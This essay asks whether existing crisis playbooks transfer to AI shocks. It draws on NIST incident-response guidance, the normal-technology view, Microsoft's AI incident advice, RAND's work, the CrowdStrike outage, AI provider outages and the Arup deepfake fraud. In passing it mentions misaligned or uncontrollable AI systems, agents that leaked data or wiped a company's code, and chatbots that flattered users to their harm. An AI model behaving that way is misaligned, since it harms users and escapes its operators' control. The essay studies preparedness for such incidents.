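# The case that lessons from past crises transfer to most AI shocks

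## The claim and the argument behind it

Some researchers and emergency planners argue that governments and firms can handle most sudden AI emergencies with the crisis plans they already have, provided they strengthen those plans. If they are right, most of the preparation is familiar work that nobody has finished. The claim matters because a government with limited money and attention must decide whether to build new institutions for AI emergencies or strengthen the bodies that already deal with cyberattacks, waves of fraud, market disruptions and power cuts. Relying on existing plans could be a mistake if the claim is wrong, because well-drilled responders could follow a plan that does not fit the emergency.

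An *AI shock* is a sudden event that AI causes or makes possible and that requires a response beyond routine operations. For example, an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its own, such as running commands or placing orders) causes an AI shock if it brings down a payment system, but a chatbot that gives one customer a wrong answer does not. A lesson from an earlier crisis *transfers* if acting on it would also reduce harm in the new kind of crisis. Resemblance between two crises is not enough to show this, because similar crises can still call for different actions.

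### What a crisis playbook is

A playbook is a written plan that fixes in advance who does what, in which order and on whose authority, in a given kind of crisis. Computer security is a convenient model because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on incident response. The current version is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The previous version, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident review.

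In one example from the guidance, criminals use phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords) to take over accounts and commit financial fraud. A firm that follows the cycle decides beforehand who may lock an account and keeps records of who signs in. When someone notices an odd payment, staff check whether it is an attack or a mistake. The next step is containment, which means stopping the harm from spreading before anyone fully understands its cause. Staff lock the accounts and freeze outgoing payments. They then reset passwords, delete whatever the attackers left behind and restore services. Finally, they work out how the message got through and change the plan.

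Much of a plan's value comes from settling in advance who has the authority to act. Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, though they note that senior leaders may reserve the largest decisions, such as shutting down a critical service. Without such a plan, an employee handling an incident at three in the morning loses time finding out whether anyone may take the payroll system offline.

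Nelson and colleagues say that organisations cannot write detailed procedures for every situation. They advise writing them for the most common incidents and for a few processes that an emergency may make urgent, such as rebuilding the system through which staff log in. Their revision also shows how quickly the details go out of date. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over within a day or two. Now they are frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and organisations need to pass on lessons while the response is still running. NIST therefore replaced the loop with six continuing functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and dropped the technical instructions, which change too often for one document to hold. Even in the field that supplies the model, the division of labour, the order of work and the settled authority last longer than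 the technical steps. If anything carries over to AI, it is likely to be those three.

Countries build the same elements into their laws and institutions. A *pre-authorised power* is a legal power that lawmakers enact before a crisis, specifying what triggers it, who holds it and what its limits are. An *exercise* is a rehearsal of a crisis, from a tabletop discussion to a live test of systems. *Information-sharing* means standing arrangements for firms and governments to report incidents and warn one another. Security researchers add *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, so that a repair is ready first.

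### The argument in four steps

The case for transfer runs as follows:

1. AI harms reach people through familiar channels, such as computer networks, payment systems, markets and supply chains.
2. Defences and trained responders already sit at those channels.
3. Playbooks act on the effects of a crisis more than on its cause, so a new cause does not make them useless.
4. Existing playbooks, once strengthened, can therefore deal with most AI shocks.

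No single author makes the case in this form. The largest contribution comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, and that societies can govern it in much the same way. They present this *normal-technology view* as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about policy. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from adoption, which is slow, and argue that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people use AI. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, summarizes the thesis as a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society,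 with many points where people can intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main illustration is phishing, which supports the first two premises together. An attacker using AI against an employee of a large company might scan social media for personal details, pick out people who have posted a lot about themselves, write a tailored message, and exploit the stolen login. None of these steps is malicious taken alone. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the information it would need is in the attacker's own code. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests cannot be the main defence against misuse. They concede that a model with far more information about its user could judge better, but giving it that information would open new security holes.

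Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effective defences are downstream of the model. Email filters catch suspicious patterns, browsers block malicious sites, operating systems prevent unauthorised access, and employees learn what to look for. These defences developed over decades in response to human attackers, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same approach to other fields. To counter AI-assisted biological weapons, they would strengthen controls on buying and screening materials. To counter AI-assisted hacking, they would strengthen the programmes that already look for flaws in software. They even apply the approach to *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, because hardened infrastructure protects against such a system as well as a malicious person.

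The second premise has some historical support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recall the computer worms that once spread across the internet and did billions of dollars of damage. Societies responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Programs that search for software flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and they have been used mainly for defence.

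The same essay makes two admissions that weaken the premise. The first is that the earlier transition was rough, and for a while teenagers could bring down leading commercial websites. The second is that many organisations, including schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, are still poorly defended. So defences exist at the channels through which AI harm arrives, but they are not necessarily adequate at each of them. In his slides for a World Bank talk on the original essay, Narayanan wrote that there is work to do on preparedness for catastrophic risk but that things are on track. The 2026 essay is more pessimistic about that work. It describes the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming and blames accumulated veto points and procedure.

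Kapoor and Narayanan also make separate arguments about jobs and misuse, which readers often conflate. They expect AI to change the labour market gradually because organisations adopt it slowly. Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how defenders respond.

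The third premise is supported by the idea of *resilience*, the capacity of a system to absorb harm, keep working and recover. Narayanan and Kapoor take this definition from Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm occurs, while liability and resilience deal with harm afterwards, although resilience involves acting beforehand to limit the later damage. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because the risks are hard to establish before people use a system, and that liability is hard to apply because causation is difficult to establish. The definition of resilience does not depend on the cause of the harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan say in 2026 that resilience improves recovery regardless of when or where a risk materialises.

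They sort resilience policies into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Value if AI becomes far more powerful than they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience of society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Foundations for good defences and policy | Research on risks, technical expertise in government, openness by developers, international cooperation | Still useful |
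| Direct defences | Early warning, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Open models, competition, several regulators in place of one | May make a superintelligent system harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the policies in the top three rows "no regret" measures and hope that people with very different expectations about AI can agree on them. They would also pursue the policies in the bottom row, but cautiously, and would be ready to change course.

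Their examples cover the contents of a crisis playbook unevenly. They include two forms of information-sharing, early warning and adverse-event reporting. They don't include exercises, although the 2026 essay does recommend red-teaming, in which trusted experts attack a system to find its gaps. They also omit pre-authorised powers, and the 2026 essay treats reliance on emergency declarations as a mark of an extraordinary intervention. A legislature would avoid much of that objection by granting limited powers in advance, but their programme does not include this.

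The policy they oppose is *nonproliferation*, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on models that anyone may download. They think it cannot be enforced, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also think it makes shocks worse, because if everyone relies on a few guarded models, society has no other defences when one is stolen or leaked. The playbook claim does not depend on opposing nonproliferation, since someone could favour strict controls on AI and still want hospitals, banks and power companies to have good emergency plans.

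### Where the argument goes beyond Narayanan and Kapoor

Both essays are about resilience in general, and applying them to crisis playbooks is an inference. An email filter works every day, whereas a playbook comes into use when the filter has failed. The phishing example therefore shows that defences can sit downstream of the model, but not that responders with an old plan would cope if those defences failed. The essays' most relevant remark is an aside about markets. It cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, as a failure that led regulators to add curbs such as circuit breakers.

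The word "most" is also an addition, and perhaps the riskiest one. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They argue that nobody has good grounds for such probabilities, because AI risk has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model. A claim about what most AI shocks will be like needs something like those probabilities. Its defenders can cite the incidents so far, but they cannot get "most" from the normal-technology view.

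In their guide, the two authors insist that "normal" does not mean predictable. Few observers foresaw that flattering chatbots would harm some users' mental health, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, did not materialise. The authors see this unpredictability as the reason for resilience, but it also makes detailed planning difficult, because a playbook covers a given kind of crisis. This suggests that plans for common effects (a network is down, money is moving to the wrong account) will stay useful longer than plans for particular AI scenarios.

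Finally, the view's proponents set limits on it. They exclude military AI. They expect people working with AI to do at least as well as AI alone in most tasks, so they do not plan for *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, and faster and more cheaply. The guide acknowledges that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves. It also mentions a joint statement being prepared with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The proponents say faster research does not refute their argument, because it concerns what happens when people deploy AI. Faster research does give defenders less time to prepare.

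### The practitioners' version

People who respond to security incidents for a living have arrived at a similar position from experience. Microsoft (2026), in *Incident response for AI*, told security teams that most of the fundamentals still hold, and it listed four principles that transfer directly:

- One person must be in command, and that person needs clear authority more than deep technical knowledge.
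- Teams should start containing the harm at once and investigate in parallel; with an AI system this might mean switching off a feature, filtering content or slowing access.
- Staff should feel safe raising an alarm early, because an unnecessary alarm costs little and a late one can cost a great deal.
- The organisation should say openly what it knows, what it suspects and what it is doing.

This advice is sound, and general enough to apply equally well after a chemical spill. Principles this general very probably carry over to AI, but that is little evidence that the more specific parts of a playbook will too, and a mismatch in those parts would do harm.

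Microsoft explains more about what AI changes. In an ordinary software incident, the same input produces the same bad output, so responders can replay events, find the faulty code and prove that a patch works. An AI model may give different answers to the same prompt. The cause of a bad answer may be a mix of the model's training data, later adjustments, the user's context and the documents it retrieved, and investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. Harm also accumulates quickly, because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one.

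AI incidents are also harder to classify. Security teams sort incidents by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and the legal definition in NIST's guidance uses the same terms. A chatbot that gives instructions for something dangerous may leave all three intact. Severity depends heavily on context, since a wrong medical answer matters more than a wrong answer about trivia. Investigators may find few records, because designers often minimize logging to protect privacy. Responders may spend days looking at violent or abusive material, which wears people down in a way that reading server logs does not.

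Microsoft's remedy is to repair in stages. Within the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, apply filters and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for the wider pattern and extend the blocks to thousands of related items, which requires automation. Repairing the source, such as by updating a classifier or adjusting the model, can take longer because the earlier steps have made it less urgent. The team keeps monitoring after every stage, because one clean test is weak evidence about a system whose answers vary. These stages follow the order of the NIST cycle, with containment on the first day and removal of the cause afterward, but there is no clear moment when someone can declare the problem fixed.

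The post reports experience and gives no figures, and Microsoft sells both AI systems and security tools. But others in the trade make the same argument. Rob Lefferts, also of Microsoft, told CRN in *Microsoft's Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks* that defending against AI-driven attacks is "also the same game", with the same monitoring and far less time to respond. In June 2026 Microsoft issued a guide for reconstructing what happened inside its Copilot and Azure AI services, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. The guide is a fair example of strengthening a playbook, because investigators already know that they must reconstruct events but need to be told where the new records are.

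Research proposals also favor adapting existing practice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness in its agenda, and suggests adapting existing practice to AI. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defends each part of its scheme by pointing to a similar part of American regimes for other security-critical sectors. Some work applies the approach even to *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treat it as a matter for emergency planning, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) maps the steps in the existing proposals onto the NIST cycle. A shared outline is weak evidence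 that the lessons transfer, because planners can include a "containment" step without having any means to contain the system.

The most direct dissent concerns critical infrastructure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security risks there, finds that existing research offers fragmented measures, including ordinary security workflows adapted for AI. It argues that responders must treat models, data, prompts, outputs, tool permissions and decision authority as possible sites of an incident. Responders must be able to quarantine these, preserve evidence, fall back to manual operation and keep the service running, where late intervention lets failures cascade. Several of those remedies are standard in security playbooks, so the disagreement with Microsoft is narrower than it looks and concerns whether an organisation can add AI to its old plan piece by piece or has to redesign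 the plan around it.

### Jackson on resilience and repair

Brian Jackson of RAND, an American policy research organisation, takes an emergency management perspective. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects a future of "normal AI accidents". The phrase comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow and is largely unrelated to Narayanan and Kapoor's use of "normal". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways no designer foresaw and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Jackson thinks that putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into power grids, logistics and finance makes such accidents more likely. His examples so far are modest: agents that leaked sensitive data or wiped a company's code, and chatbots that gave harmful advice.

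His view on transfer is close to the claim. He says that much of the existing capability stays relevant where the effects of an AI incident resemble those of other hazards, such as power cuts, fires or physical damage. Resilience measures also rarely require anyone to establish who or what was responsible, which helps when investigators cannot tell whether a criminal, a hostile state or a malfunctioning agent caused the incident. Both points support the third premise.

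However, his best example also shows the limit of that premise. A power cut caused by AI might look the same from the street as one caused by a thunderstorm, and emergency managers would open the same shelters and protect the same patients. But the repair would be different, because crews clear trees and mend lines after a storm, whereas an AI failure may require someone to shut down the system that is destabilising the grid and then clear false information out of the power company's records. Playbooks act on effects while responders are protecting people, but the cause matters a great deal once responders try to remove it.

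Responders may also lack clear legal powers. Firefighters clearly have the authority to cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether a local official may cut a data centre's power or network connection because an agent running there seems to be disrupting infrastructure elsewhere. The centre may serve many customers, and working out which system to stop could, in Jackson's words, "be impossible on any disaster-relevant timeline" unless responders and firms had prepared for it. RAND's own tabletop exercises exposed this shortfall. Jackson therefore wants governments to check their legal powers beforehand, include AI incidents in plans and exercises, and build relationships with firms to get early warning. He also wants operators to keep a way of working without AI. Every playbook that relies on manual fallback depends on this, since a firm can lose that option simply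 by redesigning its operations around AI.

Jackson offers a reason why governments might do this work, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan mostly explain why they have not. In his notional model, which uses illustrative numbers, a country that adopts advanced AI late but bears costs from AI incidents 5 per cent lower than the leader's eventually overtakes it. He explicitly sets aside the extremes of great abundance and human extinction, without dismissing them, and studies the range between, where single incidents cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. His paper shows what would help if most AI incidents fall in that range, but it assumes rather than establishes that they will.

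### What would count against the claim

Defenders of the claim can make it unfalsifiable by describing any new measure as a strengthened old one. It is reasonable to call a playbook strengthened if the responders, the order of their work and their powers stay broadly the same, but they gain speed, staff, tools or better records. A playbook is new if it needs a responder who does not exist, a power that nobody holds, or a different order of action. By this test, Microsoft's staged repair strengthens an old playbook. A power to shut off part of a data centre, where no law provides one, requires a new playbook, even if lawmakers could model it on powers they have granted elsewhere.

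Different evidence would count against each premise. The first would be weaker if an AI shock did serious harm through a channel that no existing body watches. The second would be weaker if responders existed but lacked the capacity to act, or if the harm was over before they could begin. The third would be weaker if following the established plan failed to reduce the harm or increased it, for instance because nobody could contain the damage without first understanding its cause. It would also count against transfer if people coped by ignoring the plan and improvising.

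Past crises that didn't involve AI can test only part of this claim. They can show whether a lesson was useful in its own field, and a plan that failed in the crisis it was written for is a poor choice for AI shocks. Only cases that involve AI can show whether the lesson transfers, and those are recent, few and mostly limited in their damage. They also can't settle how much it matters that the lessons transfer to "most" shocks. If existing plans fitted 99 AI shocks in 100, the claim would be true, but the remaining shock could still do more harm than all the others.

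## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres around the world. AI played no part in the fault, so the outage mainly shows how well the usual playbook for technology failures works outside AI. AI companies have since had outages with similar causes, and applying the playbook to these is a first test of whether its lessons transfer.

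### From one update to millions of crashed computers

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor on their computers to watch for signs of attack. The company updates it in two ways. New versions of the program go out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. Descriptions of new threats, which contained settings for the sensor to read rather than new code, went out faster. CrowdStrike wanted to keep up with attackers, so it didn't release these updates in stages or let customers delay them.

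CrowdStrike released the update, a threat description, at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). An automated checker should have caught an error in the update but had a bug of its own, and CrowdStrike trusted the checker partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, later told a congressional hearing that the update contained an extra input for which the sensor had no rule (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). The sensor then tried to read memory outside its permitted range, and Windows crashed.

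CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that came online later were safe, but the withdrawal did not help most of those that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) offered a workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Someone had to start the computer in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the faulty file. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) noted that some machines recovered after several restarts. Staff had to repair many of the others one at a time.

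CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July about 99 per cent of Windows sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This was close to complete recovery, because the number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week. Clearing up the error took ten days, although it had been live for little more than an hour.

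Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the crashed computers made up less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta was still cancelling flights on Monday and had cancelled more than 5,500 by then. Banks had trouble processing transactions, and some customers could not reach their accounts. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that the outage interrupted digital services in at least 759 American hospitals, and that over a fifth of the interruptions that researchers observed involved services for patients.

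The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500 and caused $5.4 billion in losses. Healthcare lost the most, at about $1.94 billion, followed by banking at about $1.15 billion, according to TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024).

### What limited the harm, and what was missing

The quick withdrawal limited the number of computers that crashed. Timing probably helped too, since the update went out just after midnight on the American east coast, when many office computers there would have been off.

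Manual fallbacks kept some essential services going. Hospitals used downtime procedures to care for patients without their usual computer systems, although some still delayed or cancelled treatment. In Phoenix, emergency dispatchers kept answering 911 calls and wrote down the details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). In Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls did not get through, so police gave the public other numbers to call. Both fallbacks depended on the telephone networks, which kept working. In Britain, people turned to cash, and the cash machine network Link reported a jump in withdrawals that morning, according to National Technology News' *Financial firms warned to prepare for tech outages after CrowdStrike chaos*.

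Public guidance and coordination sped up the repairs. CrowdStrike and Microsoft published instructions. Microsoft also assigned hundreds of engineers to work with customers and exchanged information with Amazon and Google, its main competitors in cloud computing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) posted updates until 6 August. It also warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion to send phishing messages, so security teams had to watch for fraud while they repaired computers.

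The most direct evidence that preparation helped comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which questioned firms after the outage. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports that firms that had already mapped their most important services, and the resources those services relied on, could restore them first. Rehearsing severe but plausible scenarios, including the loss of several services at once, also helped, and firms with communication plans responded faster. The FCA found minimal harm to consumers. However, it was assessing the value of its own rules and published no figures comparing prepared firms with unprepared ones, so its findings are suggestive at best.

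The biggest gap was at CrowdStrike. If the company had sent the update to a small group of computers first, it would probably have seen them crash and stopped the rollout. It has since begun to release threat descriptions in stages and to give customers more control over when they arrive. Many customers had gaps too. Firms regulated by the FCA recognised that they needed to find single points of failure and keep contact details available offline. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) drew on the office's earlier audits, which had found that federal agencies do not always make contingency plans or test them.

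The lesson about staged releases was not new. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had crashed customers' computers in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually and built a way to restore computers to a working state automatically. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, but it had not extended the practice to threat descriptions. Acting fully on the lesson from 2007 would have reduced the harm in 2024. If a lesson can fail to spread between two companies selling the same kind of product, it can easily fail to spread from cybersecurity to AI.

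### The same playbook in AI outages

OpenAI had a very similar failure a year later. At 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine operating system update disconnected many of its servers from the network, according to OpenAI's write-up. Error rates peaked at about 35 per cent for ChatGPT users and 25 per cent for businesses connecting their own software to OpenAI's models. The worst period lasted from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Engineers halted the updates and reinstalled the software on the disconnected servers.

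For the provider, the lessons from CrowdStrike about releasing updates in stages, stopping a bad one, restoring the machines and keeping customers informed apply here almost unchanged. Recovery was easier in one respect, because the broken machines were OpenAI's own and its engineers could repair them without relying on thousands of other organisations. Customers could do nothing to speed up the repair and had to wait or use something else.

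This outage is an easy test of the claim that old lessons transfer, because no AI model misbehaved and the fault could have occurred at any company with many servers. An outage like this counts as an AI shock only in the loose sense that people had come to depend on AI and suddenly lost it.

A harder test came on 3 September 2026, when three large AI providers failed at about the same time. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors across several Claude models from 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and the disruption ended at 9:16. It affected the Claude website, the coding tool Claude Code and the connection other companies' software uses to reach Claude. A routing error blocked some users from ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex from 7:43 until about 8:17, and a second period of errors followed. Some services of Grok, the model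 from SpaceXAI, were down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

The table applies the playbook to a firm that used one of these services, for example to answer customers' questions.

| Step | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AI providers, September 2026 | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | List the services that rely on the supplier | List the model, its provider, and the data centres and networks behind it | Same step, but the firm needs information that only providers have |
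| Detect | Computers crash | Requests fail, and status pages report errors | Nothing |
| Contain | Supplier withdraws the update | Provider isolates the fault; the firm pauses automated tasks that need the model | Small additions |
| Keep working | Paper, telephones, unaffected computers | Another model, or staff working without AI | The firm needs a substitute ready in advance |
| Recover | Customers repair their own computers | Provider restores the service; the firm checks for half-finished tasks | Most of the work moves to the provider |
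| Learn | Supplier publishes a detailed cause | Providers publish brief, separate explanations | Same step, with less to learn from |

Most of the steps still apply, and the firm's main new task is to have a substitute ready. A second model is the obvious choice, but it may respond differently to the same instructions, so the firm has to test it on its own work before an outage. Firms get plenty of chances to practise switching, because short outages at one provider are common. *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI had its fourth incident in four days on 25 July 2026. Several providers fail together much less often, as Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) on the morning of 3 September, so a firm may not discover until such an outage that its backup has failed too.

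### When responders depend on the system that failed

Critics of the playbook approach can object that responders may rely on the system that has failed, as some did in July 2024. In Columbus, Ohio, firefighters could not receive dispatch information in their vehicles, and police could not look up licence plates from theirs. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, had trouble logging in to their desktop computers and worked by phone or through web applications. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024) reported that outages at local emergency call centres also affected hospitals.

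AI could make this problem worse. Claude Code and Codex both had errors on 3 September, so a team that used either one to diagnose faults might have lost it while its own systems were failing. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably want defenders to have more AI tools, but each added tool is another that responders may have to work without.

Continuity planners sensibly recommend keeping a manual fallback, rehearsing it and arranging a second supplier. The Phoenix dispatchers show that a manual fallback can work. After the CrowdStrike outage, some British financial firms considered buying devices with different operating systems, so that one bad update could not stop every device.

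How much a second supplier helps depends on what has failed. On 18 November 2025, a networking company's faulty configuration blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours, but the phone apps and the connection for business software kept working, so customers could still reach the same model (OpenAI, 2025). In June 2025, the fault was in OpenAI's own servers, and customers would have needed a different provider. Even that might not have worked in September 2026, when several providers had outages at once. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) concludes that switching models does little good in such cases.

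Rival models can also share equipment. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre owned by SpaceX, the company behind Grok. On 3 September SpaceX reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Claude had an overlapping outage, which Anthropic blamed on an infrastructure problem without saying where it was. Nobody has confirmed that the two failures were connected, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the overlap was a coincidence. But a firm that kept Grok as its backup for Claude could have relied on the same building for both without knowing it.

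Customers cannot easily check for this. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that unless the cause of overlapping failures is clear, businesses cannot judge how concentrated their dependencies are or how likely a repeat is. He recommended using several models and mapping the infrastructure beneath them, but that mapping requires providers to disclose more than they did in September.

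A backup can also fail because too many people turn to it. Some users suggested that ChatGPT had struggled because people moved there from Claude and Grok. OpenAI blamed a routing error, so those users may well be wrong, but the risk exists either way. If thousands of firms plan to use the same second supplier, each plan can look sound even though the supplier can't serve them all at once. A firm can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but it then has to pay for hardware that may sit idle most of the time.

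The other fallback that does not depend on an AI provider is to work without AI. As Jackson warns, firms can lose this option by redesigning their operations around AI. The Phoenix dispatchers could take notes by hand because they were already at their desks and knew the work. A company that has handed most of its customer service to AI may no longer have enough people to take it back, even if its written plan is good. An exercise would reveal the shortage if its scenario were the loss of several AI providers at once. After September 2026, that scenario easily meets the FCA's standard of severe but plausible.

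## Deepfake payment fraud and the recall of stolen money

In January 2024 criminals used a faked video call to steal HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering firm. Unlike the outages, the theft was deliberate, and AI was central to it. The case is a good test of the phishing argument because banks have spent years building defences that act on a payment regardless of the message that prompted it.

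### The fraud on Arup

In mid-January a finance employee at Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The message asked for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues seems to have settled the doubts.

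Everyone else on the call was fake. According to police statements in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the criminals had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfake technology, AI that imitates a person's face or voice, to impersonate them. Tech Monitor reported that Baron Chan, a senior police officer, believed the criminals had downloaded the videos in advance and added AI-generated voices. If so, the call may have been closer to a prepared recording than to a live conversation.

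The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts over about a week, and realised it was a scam only after contacting headquarters, according to Business Insider. By the time police received a report on 29 January, all the money was gone. Police had made no arrests by May, when Arup confirmed that the criminals had used "fake voices and images" (Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*). Neither Arup nor the police are known to have announced recovering any of the money.

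AI made a false confirmation convincing, but the rest of the fraud was old. Criminals have long posed as senior managers who need an urgent, confidential payment made, which British banks call CEO fraud. The FBI's nearest category is business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or hacked email accounts to misdirect a firm's payments.

### How the fraud playbook works

The first step is to confirm an unusual request through a second channel. An employee who receives an emailed instruction might call the sender on a number from the firm's own directory. Arup's employee did get a second channel, but the criminals supplied it. The rule therefore needs a small change to require that the person paying start the call, using contact details the firm already holds. Contacting headquarters eventually exposed the fraud, and doing so a week earlier would probably have prevented it.

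Next, the payer's bank compares the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account, and warns the customer if they differ. This helps when someone means to pay a solicitor and a criminal has substituted another account number. Whether it would have helped Arup depends on the names the criminals gave the employee, and they could have used a story about a secret deal to explain an unfamiliar name.

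Banks can also hold a payment that looks unusual for the customer while they ask questions. Fifteen large transfers in a week would look unusual on most accounts, though perhaps less so on a multinational engineering firm's. British branch staff who suspect that a customer is being cheated can call the police through a scheme called the Banking Protocol. The scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

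Once the money has left the victim's account, the victim's bank has to warn the receiving bank before the criminals move it again. British banks share a platform where they can open a case in real time and send the details directly to the receiving bank.

The last step is to freeze and recall the money. In the United States, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, connects victims, banks and police. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, victims should contact their own bank at once, ask it to reverse the payment, and request a letter protecting the receiving bank from liability. They also file a complaint with the FBI that includes the account details. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If it learns the money has already moved to another account, it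 can ask for a freeze there too. For transfers abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and FBI offices overseas.

None of the steps after the first requires knowing how the criminals deceived the victim. A bank handles a freeze request the same way whether the criminals used a forged letter or a deepfake.

One report can also protect a later victim. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a house buyer in Missouri. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank about the transfer, and the sending bank recalled it.

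### How often recall succeeds

According to the FBI's latest report, the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the team acted on 3,900 incidents in 2025, in which criminals tried to steal $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, a success rate of 58 per cent. The table compares this with two earlier years, using the FBI's *2020 IC3 Report* and *2024 IC3 Annual Report*.

| Year | Attempted theft in the team's cases | Frozen | Success rate |
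|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $462 million | $380 million | 82% |
| 2024 | $848 million | $562 million | 66% |
| 2025 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The FBI's *2019 IC3 Report* gives a rate of 79 per cent for the team's first full year. So the team now freezes far more money than it did then, but a smaller share of what criminals try to take.

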